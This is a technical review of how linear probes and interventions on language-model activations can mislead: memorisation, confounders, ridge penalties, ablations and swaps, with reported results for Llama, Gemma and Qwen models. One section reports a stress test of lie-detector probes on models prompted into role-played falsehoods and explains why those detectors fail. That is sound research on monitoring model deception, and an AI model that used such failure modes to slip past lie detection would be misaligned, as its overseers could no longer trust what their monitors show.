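A probe is trained only to predict labels, so it can succeed without finding anything the model uses. If it has thousands of weights and a few hundred examples, it can memorise the labels. It can also rely on something that correlates with the concept in the training texts, such as topic, wording or length. Even with plenty of well-matched data, the fitting method can put most of the weight on directions in which the activations hardly vary. Testing on new examples usually reveals memorisation but can miss the other two problems.

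### Enough weights to fit any labels

Suppose we train a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B for 200 prompts, and we want it to output +1 for positive prompts and −1 for negative ones:

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ for i = 1, …, 200

The activations have 4,096 entries, so these are 200 equations with 4,097 unknowns. They have a solution for any labels as long as no activation is an exact weighted average of the others, even allowing negative weights. So even if we labelled the prompts by flipping a coin, some probe would separate them perfectly. With more than 4,097 examples, some labellings are no longer separable, but a random labelling is still more likely than not to be separable until there are about twice as many examples as unknowns.

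The coin-flip probe is right half the time on new prompts, so a held-out test exposes it. Many studies also retrain their probes on shuffled labels to see how well the same procedure scores when there is nothing to find. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for a three-class task. The probe on Llama-3.2-3B was 82% accurate with the real labels and 33.5% accurate with shuffled ones, about what guessing would give.

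This control also accounts for any gain from unequal classes or from picking the best of many layers. It can't reveal a confounder, though, because shuffling the labels also breaks their link to the confounder.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A held-out test may not detect memorisation if the test set repeats items from the training set. For example, the training and test data for a part-of-speech probe may both contain the word "the" thousands of times. The probe could memorise each word's usual part of speech and use the activation only to identify the word.

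In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising arbitrary labels. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag for every occurrence of the word, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word, but the memorised tags also apply to the test set because the same words recur there. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

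The table shows some of their results in percent for ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags, but its score on the random tags shows that it can memorise nearly the whole vocabulary. Its small lead is therefore poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech non-linearly. Linear probes can memorise a lot too, since the linear probe's 71.2% on the random tags is far above chance for 45 tags. Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real task, not that it did.

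Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and helps the probe there. An early peak in probe accuracy across the layers of Gemma or LLaMA-3 could have the same cause.

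*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used a similar control on models including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The study trained small neural networks to predict the answer to a word task from an activation, and counted a prediction as correct if the answer was among the network's top ten tokens. On tasks such as naming a word's category, the network for base Gemma-2-9B scored 93.4%, while a matching network trained on shuffled answers scored 19.9%. On the colours of objects, the network for base Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.4%, but its control scored 88.2%. There are so few common colours that ten guesses usually include the right one, whatever the activation contains.

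Nadaf also counted 591 networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly, 426 of which scored below 10% on new examples. An ordinary held-out test exposed those failures. The colour result was more misleading because it looked good on new examples too.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* adapts the control to chains of reasoning, where a probe might predict an activation's label from its position in the chain. One version shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so a probe can learn each position's success rate but nothing about individual questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on the unshuffled labels had an AUROC 0.284 higher on average than these control probes, so position alone doesn't explain their success.

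Control tasks test whether a probe's good score is trustworthy. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) points out that these tasks don't show when a poor score means the information is missing, since the probe may have had too few examples.

### When the labels go together with something else

A confounded probe can pass all of these tests, because the correlation it relies on is real and holds in the test set too. More data of the same kind won't help.

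*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens. The study tested whether probes recognise falsehoods that a model produces while playing a role. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered about 1,500 factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once under an instruction such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." The study kept only questions that the models answered truthfully as the assistant and falsely in the role.

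In this dataset, every true answer follows the assistant instruction and every false one follows a role instruction, so a probe could get a perfect score from the instruction alone. Several earlier lie detectors were trained on data with the same flaw.

Von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same role instruction, so that only the answers differed. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed in this setup.

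Even these pairs differ in more than truth. The false answer also follows the role instruction, agrees with the role's beliefs and is probably the one to which the model assigns a higher probability. The researchers therefore built three more test sets, one for each of these properties, in which the false answer has the property and the true answer lacks it. In the compliance set, for example, the model has to calculate 7 + 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

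Suppose, for example, that truth adds 1 to the first coordinate of an activation and compliance adds 3 to the second. If all the true answers in the training data comply and none of the false ones do, the class averages are (1, 3) and (0, 0), and the difference in means is (1, 3). In the bracket test, the true answer "(13)" has the activation (1, 0) and scores 1, while the false answer "[11]" has the activation (0, 3) and scores 9. The probe ranks the false answer higher, even though the first coordinate alone would separate the two.

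Adding true answers that don't comply and false answers that do, each in the same number as the existing answers of that class, fixes this. The averages for true and false answers become (1, 1.5) and (0, 1.5), so the difference in means is (1, 0) and compliance no longer affects the score.

All eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on elementary facts, with added examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction. This probe separated true from false answers best overall and passed all three tests. Since the older probes were also linear, their training data explain their failures better than their linear form does. However, the new training data directly address one of the three confounders, so passing the tests is weaker evidence that the probe can handle confounders nobody has thought of.

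A confounded direction may still affect the model's output. A model that follows instructions probably uses information about compliance, so steering along this direction could have a strong effect, but it would still be a mistake to call the direction "truth".

### Matched pairs and text-only baselines

The most direct protection is a minimal pair, two texts that differ only in the concept. For *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, Braun (2026) wrote 56 such pairs for each of four features of Japanese, matching topic, fluency and sentence structure within each pair. The study used TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese model, rather than Gemma or LLaMA-3. It also tested behaviour by measuring how often the model's preferred continuation changed when the situation in the prompt changed.

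For polite forms, the probe was 96% accurate and the model's preference changed in 93% of pairs. For indirect refusals, the probe was 95% accurate, but the preference changed in only 43% of pairs. Braun attributes this gap to a correlation between politeness and continuation length in the pairs. But the probe used the activation at the end of the prompt, before either continuation, so the difference in length more likely distorted the behavioural test than the probe's result. The comparison therefore does not establish which measure is wrong.

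Another check is to train a classifier on the text alone. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares such classifiers with linear probes that sort requests by the capabilities they require, along three axes. A prediction counts as correct only if it is right on all three axes. The test includes 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording.

| Method | 920 ordinary requests | 220 misleading requests |
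|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Probe on Gemma-2-9B | 94.8% | 60.9% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |

The probes lose about a third of their accuracy on the misleading requests, which suggests that they relied partly on wording. But their lead over word counts doubles from about 11 to 22 points, so they also pick up something that word counts miss.

If matched pairs are too hard to write, researchers can hold out whole groups of texts. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) leaves entire types of scenario out of the training data, and *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* does the same with sentence templates. A probe that had learned to recognise one kind of event or phrase should do worse on the held-out texts. This only works for confounders that differ between the groups. If the positive texts are longer in every scenario, the probe can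 still predict the label from length.

### The weight on each component

The third cause is how the probe is fitted. Emneby and colleagues compare ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear regression, with ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights.

They first rotate the activations into their principal components. The coordinates along these directions are uncorrelated, so the squared error has no terms that mix the weights of different components, and we can calculate each weight separately. Let zⱼ be the coordinate of example j along one component and fⱼ the number the probe should predict, both shifted to have an average of zero. The weight w then minimises

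Σⱼ (w·zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

The derivative is zero when w·(Σ zⱼ² + λ) = Σ zⱼfⱼ. Dividing both sides by the number of examples, n, gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

Here the covariance is between the component and the target, and the variance is the component's. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares.

Now take a component that has nothing to do with the target. In a finite sample, its covariance with the target won't be exactly zero. Its typical size is σ_v·σ_f/√n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Dividing by the variance σ_v² gives an unpenalised weight of about

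σ_f / (σ_v·√n)

This weight grows without limit as the component's variance approaches zero. A ridge penalty keeps the denominator from falling below λ/n, so the weight shrinks towards zero instead.

The table applies the formula to three invented components, using the sample size and penalty of the experiment below (n = 8,000 and λ = 10,000, so λ/n = 1.25). The target has a standard deviation of 1.

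| Component | Standard deviation | Covariance with target | Weight, no penalty | Weight, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the target | 2 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Unrelated, hardly varies | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.12 | 0.00009 |
| Unrelated, varies a lot | 100 | 1.12 | 0.00011 | 0.00011 |

Without a penalty, the second component has 98% of the total squared weight, so the probe points almost entirely in a direction unrelated to the target. In the earlier LDA example, the large weight on text length improved the predictions, whereas here the weight only fits noise. The ridge penalty removes this weight but keeps most of the first component's weight.

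The third row shows that high variance alone doesn't give a component a large weight in ridge regression. As λ grows very large, the weights become proportional to the components' covariances with the label, so a component with zero covariance gets no weight, however much it varies.

### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues tested this on 8,000 people born in the twentieth century, using the birth-year prompts and swaps described earlier. They took the layer 8 activation of Llama-2-7B at the last token of each name and scaled the birth years to a variance of 1. The intervention loss is the average squared difference, in decades, between the model's prediction after a swap and the source person's true decade.

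They fitted ridge probes with about a dozen penalties, training each only to predict the birth year, then chose the penalty with the lowest intervention loss. For comparison, they used DAS, which learns its direction directly from the swaps.

| Direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle from DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
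| Ridge probe, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The unpenalised probe predicts birth years best on the data used to fit it, but swapping along its direction gives a loss of 13.7, the same as leaving the model alone. Swapping along the ridge probe's direction halves the loss, even though that probe wasn't trained on swaps. These losses are squared errors, so the typical error falls from 3.7 decades to 2.7, compared with 2.5 for DAS. The swaps therefore control the output only partially, although some of the remaining error may come from birth years the model doesn't know.

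Swapping values along the unpenalised direction barely changes the activation, because people's values along it have a standard deviation of only about 0.14. A larger change might have an effect, but it would use values that the activations don't naturally take.

Combining many weak components didn't change the predicted decade. DAS searched all combinations of the 100 components with the largest unpenalised weights and found no direction that did. On a separate half of the data, the estimated covariances for 3,976 of the 4,096 components were within three standard errors of zero, as we'd expect if most components were unrelated to birth year. The ridge probe also gave little weight to the component with the highest variance, which was about 6,700 times the variance along the ridge direction.

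Testing on held-out data can partly reveal the problem. When the probes were trained on 80% of the data, the unpenalised probe's error was 0.05 on the training data and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's was almost the same on both (0.27 and 0.28). But an error of 0.38 still means that the unpenalised probe explains about 62% of the variation in birth years, which a researcher who tested only that probe might take for a good result.

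### Why a held-out test can fail completely

In their second experiment, Emneby and colleagues used a toy model for which the held-out test does not reveal the problem. They trained a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional activations on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The best predictor of the next token tracks the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. The researchers trained probes to read these probabilities from the model's activations.

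The experiment used every possible sequence of one to eight tokens, weighted by its probability, so there was no sampling noise. The unpenalised probe had a prediction error of 0.000095, compared with 0.0040 for the ridge probe. But changing the activations along the unpenalised probe's directions had almost no effect on the output. Its intervention loss was 0.214, compared with 0.0020 for the ridge probe and 0.0019 for DAS.

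On held-out sequences, the unpenalised probe's error was still less than a tenth of the ridge probe's (0.00043 against 0.0049), but the unpenalised probe remained useless for changing the output.

A held-out test lowers a probe's score only if the probe relies on covariances that disappear in new data. In the toy model, some directions hardly vary but have a small, stable covariance with the target, so giving them large weights improves predictions on new sequences too. This works even if the model's later computation doesn't respond to these directions.

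The toy model may exaggerate the error in the probe's direction. In the experiment on the full set of sequences, 91.5% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight was on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. The standard deviation is therefore about a billionth, small enough to be rounding error.

The evidence from language models also covers only one attribute in one model, which is older than LLaMA-3. The formula applies to regression on a number, while most probes are classifiers. It shows why an unpenalised probe is likely to point in the wrong direction, but it doesn't prove that a ridge probe will find the direction the model uses. The researchers also measured the main intervention losses on the same data they used to fit the directions, which probably favours DAS most because it was trained on that loss.

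The choice of penalty also matters. *RAPTOR* (2026) chooses the ridge penalty for logistic probes by validation accuracy and reports that the resulting directions steer reliably. In the toy model, however, the useless probe had the lower held-out error. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by its effect in interventions.

### Tests on Gemma and LLaMA-3

The closest test on the newer models is the comparison of directions of the form (Σ + λI)⁻¹d by Sadeghi and Becker, described earlier. It also helps to extend the argument to classification. Ridge regression on two class labels gives exactly these directions, apart from how λ is scaled. Along each principal component of the variation within the classes, the weight is

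difference in means / (variance + λ)

This is the birth-year formula with the difference in means in place of the covariance. Sadeghi and Becker had fewer training examples than dimensions, so in many directions the examples didn't vary within either class. As λ approaches zero, only these directions keep any weight. The probe then gives every positive training example one score and every negative training example another, just as the coin-flip probe does.

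Detection worked best with a penalty close to the average within-class variance, where the AUROC was 0.96–0.98. Steering worked best with penalties about 10 to 300 times that variance. The best penalty for detection was smaller than the best penalty for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Choosing the penalty by validation score would therefore have given a weaker steering direction in these models too, at least for truthfulness and sentiment.

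But a larger penalty isn't always better. When the researchers used the same text format for probing and steering truthfulness in Gemma, a probe near the best detection penalty steered 30% more strongly than the difference in means, which is what a probe approaches as the penalty grows very large. In LLaMA, the corresponding probe had only 29% of the effect of the difference in means. As with birth years, the best penalty can lie between the extremes, and finding it takes an experiment.

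*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives another example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using prompts with conflicting instructions. At layer 12, a mass-mean direction separated the classes best, but steering with it gave poor control and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four logistic probes, one for each type of conflict, steered the model better.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured directly which directions the later layers respond to. For a small push of size α along a direction v, they estimate the change in the next-token probabilities as

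½α²·vᵀGv

The matrix G is calculated from the derivatives of the model's output with respect to the activation. The output's response to changes in the activation was concentrated in a median of about 25 of 3,584 directions in Gemma-2-9B and about 47 of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. These directions varied by context. Across four models, the output was less sensitive to logistic probe directions than to the difference in means, but more sensitive to them than to random directions.

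When each probe for 50 concepts was retrained using only the 128 directions with the strongest average response, the median steering score rose by 118% in Gemma and 17% in Llama. Scores often reached about the level of the difference in means. Median detection accuracy across the four models fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

The ordinary probes had therefore put weight on directions that the later layers hardly respond to, although those directions added only about three points of accuracy. The restricted probe also has far fewer weights to fit, so it can memorise less, which may explain part of the improvement.

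## What happens when a concept direction is removed, swapped or traced through the model?

Removing or swapping a concept direction can change the model's output, but sometimes it changes only the probe's output. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, swapping a single feature that represents plural nouns shifts the model's choice between verbs such as "is" and "are". In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, however, removing many of the features behind a toxicity probe doesn't change the model's next word. Even when a swap changes the output, it may do so through a path that the model doesn't normally use, so the result needs checking.

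### What each test can establish

Removing a direction tests whether the model depends on it. Suppose we project out the sentiment direction at the full stop in the soup example. If the model's text stays the same, either the model doesn't depend on the sentiment at that point or there is another copy of it elsewhere, perhaps at the word "delicious". If the text changes, the removal may have damaged the model's processing more generally, so researchers compare the result with the effect of removing random directions.

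Adding a direction to a model's activations tests whether the direction is enough to shift the model's behaviour. An effect, such as the one researchers found for the refusal direction, shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that the model normally encodes anything along it.

Interchange tests whether the value along the direction carries the concept. It is the most demanding of the three tests because it succeeds only if the new output is the one the source input implies.

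In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed information from BERT, an early transformer, to test whether the model used it. For example, they tested whether BERT needs information about parts of speech to predict a missing word. Removing one probe's direction is often not enough, because a new probe may still find the information in other directions. They therefore trained a linear probe, projected out its direction, and repeated this with new probes until linear probes failed. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

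### Features behind the probe and features behind the next word

Removing a direction shows whether it matters, but not how the model produces it. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced the scores of four probes back to earlier layers. They replaced the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that rebuilds the MLPs' outputs from sparse features, much as an SAE rebuilds an activation. They then fixed the attention patterns and the other non-linear steps at their values for the prompt. In this simplified model, contributions from different paths add up, so it is possible to calculate how much each feature adds to any chosen value, such as a probe's score.

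Researchers usually trace the logit of the next word. Palit and colleagues traced both this logit and the probe's score, which is the dot product of the activation with a difference in means. In each prompt, some features matter only for the probe, some only for the next word and some for both. They removed each group in turn, using 50 prompts per concept. Each of the last three columns in the table gives the probe's score after the removal and the share of prompts whose most likely next word changed.

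| Model and concept | Probe accuracy | Normal score | Probe-only features removed | Output-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 90.0% | 102.52 | 41.28 (0%) | 101.82 (100%) | 36.50 (38%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 80.1% | 28.31 | −12.11 (0%) | 28.70 (100%) | 0.57 (30%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, reasoning | 87.6% | −21.44 | −16.39 (0%) | −20.91 (92%) | −11.24 (17%) |
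| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | 88.2% | 41.87 | 29.84 (25%) | 41.84 (100%) | 2.93 (67%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | 90.9% | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, sentiment | 63.0% | −0.47 | 2.40 (0%) | −0.48 (100%) | 0.45 (25%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, reasoning | 76.5% | 0.60 | 0.39 (0%) | 0.57 (100%) | −0.33 (58%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness | 55.2% | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

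In Llama, removing the probe-only features for toxicity lowers the toxicity score below zero without changing the next word in any prompt, while removing the output-only features changes the next word in every prompt but not the score. Palit and colleagues conclude that the model uses separate mechanisms to represent a concept and to produce the next word.

Some rows support this less well than others. The truthfulness probe in Llama is barely better than guessing and has only about 11 features of its own, so its unchanged score is weak evidence. The sentiment score in Llama rises past zero and ends up about five times as far from it as it started, although the paper describes the change as a rise towards zero.

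The separation is also partly built into the method. A feature counts as probe-only if tracing shows that it contributes to the probe but not much to the next word, so removing it should have little effect on the next word. Features in layers after the probe can't affect its score. The experiment confirms that the tracing sorted the features correctly, but it is weaker evidence of how separate the two mechanisms are.

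In Gemma, removing the shared features lowers the toxicity score slightly more than removing the probe-only features does, and it changes the next word in 38% of prompts. For truthfulness, removing the shared features lowers the score by 93% and changes the next word in 67% of prompts. Much of the probe's score therefore comes from features that also affect the next word.

The test covers only one word, which may not depend on the concept. In an example from the paper, a harassment report quotes a toxic message and the next sentence begins "The platform", which the model might continue with "removed". The words "harassment report" could be enough to produce that continuation. Testing whether the model uses the quotation's toxicity would require a prompt in which a polite quotation leads to a different answer.

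Tracing can also show what a probe has learned. Palit and colleagues trained the toxicity probe on pairs of offensive and polite sentences with the same meaning, so that it couldn't rely on the topic. But the sentences still differ in their offensive words, and two first-layer features for insults and expletives account for much of the probe's score in Gemma. For the reasoning probe, they contrasted questions that need several facts with questions that need one. A feature that responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual" appeared in the graphs of 71 several-fact prompts and no one-fact prompts. The probe may therefore partly recognise a type of question.

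The feature descriptions also need some caution. The feature that supposedly detects expletives and slurs is active in 87 of 100 film-review prompts, about equally for positive and negative reviews, so it evidently responds to more than its label suggests.

### When the yes/no answer disagrees with the probe

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) studied a case in which the probe is right but the model's answer is wrong, using Qwen2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek models rather than Gemma or LLaMA. Each prompt is a description of a made-up world that contradicts common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, followed by a yes/no question about cause and effect. Each prompt also has a counterpart that reverses cause and effect.

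A logistic probe trained only on commonsense examples recovered the answer that the prompt supports in 97–100% of 80 such cases, while the models' own yes/no answers were right in only 35–53%. A control probe trained on arbitrary labels for each pair of events reached 64–69%, so memorising the events doesn't explain the first probe's score. However, Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the labels partly coincide with the format of the question.

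To test whether the model uses the concept, they subtracted the activations of paired prompts and took the direction along which the differences were largest. At layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B, they measured how much the next-word probabilities differed between the two prompts in a pair, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The table shows how this divergence changed after each removal, over 30 pairs.

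| What they removed | Change in the difference between paired prompts |
|---|---|
| Direction from commonsense pairs | −96.3% |
| Direction from pairs with nonsense words | −31.7% |
| Random direction | +0.7% |
| All linearly readable information about the label | −21.6% |

Ding and Zhang take the first row as evidence that the model uses the direction. Removing a random direction has almost no effect, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. But the last row complicates this interpretation, because removing everything a linear probe can read about the label has a much smaller effect. The direction from the commonsense pairs therefore probably carries more than the label.

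Ding and Zhang then tried to change the answers by setting the component along this direction to a new value. Accuracy on the 80 cases stayed between 49% and 51%, compared with 50% before. They consider this inconclusive, since a change of less than about ten points could be chance.

The two experiments also change the component by very different amounts. The component averages 26.25 on commonsense prompts, with a standard deviation of 3.79. Projecting it out sets it to zero, about seven standard deviations below that average. Setting it to the commonsense average raises it by only about 2 on the other prompts, from an average of 24.09 to 26.25. The larger change may have an effect that no natural difference between prompts would have.

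Another weakness of the swap is that it gives every prompt the same average value. About half the correct answers are "no", so a single value can't indicate which answer is right for a given prompt. A better test would give each prompt its partner's value and check whether the answer reverses.

Replacing the whole activation at layer 27 with one from a commonsense prompt corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers. Using an activation from a random prompt corrected 13, and adding only the average difference corrected 8. Layer 27 is the model's last layer, followed only by the final normalisation and the unembedding, so after the replacement the model gives the other prompt's answer. The 24 corrections are therefore cases where that answer was also right for the original question, and they provide little evidence about how the model represents causes.

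The best evidence that Qwen2.5-7B can use the information is that its accuracy was only 26% when asked whether one event caused the other, but 99% when it had to choose between two arrows labelled A and B. The correct arrow was always A, so a preference for the first option may have helped. That preference can't fully explain the result, because the model chose A in fewer than 40% of cases when the options were "Yes" and "No" statements. Whether a model uses a representation can therefore depend on the answer format.

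### How plural nouns lead to plural verbs

The predicted effect of a swap is easier to check with grammatical number, because a plural subject takes a plural verb. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) compared prompts such as "The man in the park" and "The men in the park". They measured the model's preference for singular over plural verbs across 367 verb pairs, including "is" and "are", giving more weight to the verbs the model was likely to use.

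For each feature of a sparse autoencoder, they replaced its strength on the noun with its strength in the partner sentence. They then calculated

strength of the effect = (preference after the swap − preference before) / (partner's preference − preference before)

Suppose the preference is +2 for "man" and −2 for "men". If changing one feature of "men" moves the preference to 0, the effect is (0 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 0.5, or half the effect of changing the word itself.

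Autoencoders trained on the embedding matrices of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B revealed one main plural feature in each model. The table shows the effect of swapping this feature in both directions. In the last row, the relevant noun is the second one, such as "dogs" in "The man that the dogs".

| Prompt | Gemma, plural to singular | Gemma, singular to plural | Llama, plural to singular | Llama, singular to plural |
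|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The men in the park" | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| "The men that the dog sees" | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| "The man that the dogs" | 1.10 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

One feature out of thousands accounts for between a quarter and all of the effect of changing the word. In the two larger models, Solinsky and Pakhomov found only one feature for singular nouns with a clear effect. They conclude that these models mark plurals and treat the singular as the default. In Gemma, removing the plural mark works better than adding it, which fits the idea that the model defaults to the singular when the mark is gone. But in Llama, adding the mark usually works better, so the two models may handle plurals differently.

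Solinsky and Pakhomov traced the path between layers only in Pythia-70M, a much smaller, six-layer model. There, the first MLP turns the plural information in the noun's embedding into a plural feature on the noun. Attention carries the information to the last token, either directly or through the token right after the noun. At the last token, other features make plural verbs more likely, mainly by suppressing a feature that favours singular verbs by default. Swapping one plural feature on the noun from plural to singular moved a plural-verb feature at the last token by 75% of the usual difference.

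The path also explains some of the model's grammatical errors. In a phrase such as "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for", Pythia copies the plural information from "birds" to every token in the clause that follows. This helps when the verb for "birds" comes, but it pushes the model toward a plural verb after "The boys that the mother", where the next verb belongs to "mother" and should be singular. Removing the copied feature from the last token made the model favour singular verbs more strongly.

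Adding a feature can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that feature for the same purpose. When the researchers added one feature to prompts like "The men that the dog sees", the model strongly favoured plural verbs. But in normal runs, that feature depended on whether the second noun ("dog") was singular or plural, so the model wasn't using it to make the verb agree with "men". The researchers also found several features on plural nouns that a probe could have used to recognise plurals, but changing those features had no effect on verbs.

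A search for important features can miss some of them. In Pythia, the researchers estimated each feature's effect from the gradient, which describes very small changes, and then tested only the most promising features. This method missed important features in Gemma and Llama, so there they swapped every embedding feature one by one, 16,384 in Gemma and 32,768 in Llama.

### DAS and sparse autoencoders on the same variables

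These studies each use their own tasks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark that includes Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. One of its two parts tests how well different methods locate a variable inside the model. Its tasks are two-digit arithmetic, school science questions, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

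Every prompt comes with fixed partner prompts for swaps. For example, the variable might be the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, and the partner might be a question whose answer is in position B. If a method has found the variable, replacing the part it selected with the same part from the partner should make the model choose B in the original question too. This test only makes sense if the model can do the task. Gemma-2-2B answers all the colour questions correctly and Llama-3.1-8B 92% of them, but Gemma gets only 43% of the subtractions right.

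DAS located the variables best overall. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did no better than the plain coordinates of the activation, which require no training. This agrees with the weak steering results for SAE features on AxBench. However, DAS has an advantage here because it trains on swaps like those in the test, while an autoencoder does not.

The benchmark is more informative about methods than about semantic categories, since an answer's position isn't a concept like "animal" or "truth". Its ranking also isn't final, as *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a follow-up competition, describes significant gains from low-dimensional and non-linear ways of dividing up the activations. Only one team entered this part of the competition, with two methods.

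### Swaps that activate an unused path

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) calls it an interpretability illusion when a swap works by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is +1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones, but later layers read only the second coordinate, which is always 0. The activation then encodes sentiment, but the model doesn't use it. A probe along the direction (1, 1)/√2 still separates the classes perfectly, and swapping along that direction changes the output. The table shows this swap for a negative text, (−1, 0), with a positive text, (1, 0), as the source.

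| What we swap | New activation | Change in the coordinate that later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| Component along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | +1 |
| Component along (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |

The swap in the first row turns a difference that doesn't affect the model's output into a change that does. Makelov and colleagues found a close match to this pattern in GPT-2, on the task with Mary and John, when they swapped along a direction in the eighth MLP that distinguished the order of the names. The part of that direction that had no effect on the next matrix's output separated the two orders much better than the part that did. The illusion was slightly stronger when they swapped 100 dimensions instead of one.

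Wu and other developers of DAS disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. They argued that even sensible explanations can meet the definition of an illusion, and that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov's team trained and evaluated the directions. A direction can include a component that the next matrix ignores and still carry a value that the model uses, so finding such a component doesn't prove that the direction is an illusion.

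*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes swapping the whole activation at the same place as a simpler check. This requires no training and transfers whatever the model normally computes there. In the example, swapping the whole activation has no effect, so the effect of the swap along (1, 1)/√2 doesn't reflect what the model normally computes there.

They also prove that, for small changes, the effects of swapping orthogonal parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole. In the table, +1 and −1 add up to 0. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. This can happen for ordinary reasons, such as another noun in the sentence that favours a different verb. Such an excess is neither proof that the model doesn't use the direction nor evidence that the method has found the concept more precisely. The effect of 1.10 for Gemma's plural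 feature is a small example, since swapping the noun's whole embedding should give about 1.

Larger excesses are common with DAS because it is usually trained with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the probability of the source's answer rises. In Llama-3.2-3B, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to change which language the model gives for a city. At the last activation before the output, swapping the learned direction had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation on all 100 test pairs. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead used a squared error with the whole activation's effect as the target, and this also held across the fourteen models they tested. The birth-year experiment also used a squared error, so its training did not reward overshooting the correct decade.

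In earlier layers, swapping the direction found by DAS with cross-entropy also had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation at most of the places tested, including some where swapping the whole activation had no significant effect. A map of such results could therefore place a concept in layers that the model doesn't normally use to pass it on.

Swapping the whole activation of a single token can also miss an effect, because the other tokens still carry the original information. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also measured how much each place adds when they swap it together with another part of the sentence. MIB includes whole-activation swaps as a baseline, but a score based on the share of correct answers can hide cases where a direction has a larger effect than the whole-activation swap. Once the whole swap makes the model prefer the predicted answer, a direction with three times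 the effect gets the same score.

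## Does a direction found on one dataset hold on others?

A direction found on one dataset usually works on similar texts, but it can fail when the grammar, the task or the conversation changes. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for truth. In LLaMA-3 and Gemma, a direction trained on true and false statements about some topics carries over to other topics. It is much less reliable for classifying the model's own answers as true or false, and a conversation can reverse it.

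### Why the word "not" broke early truth directions

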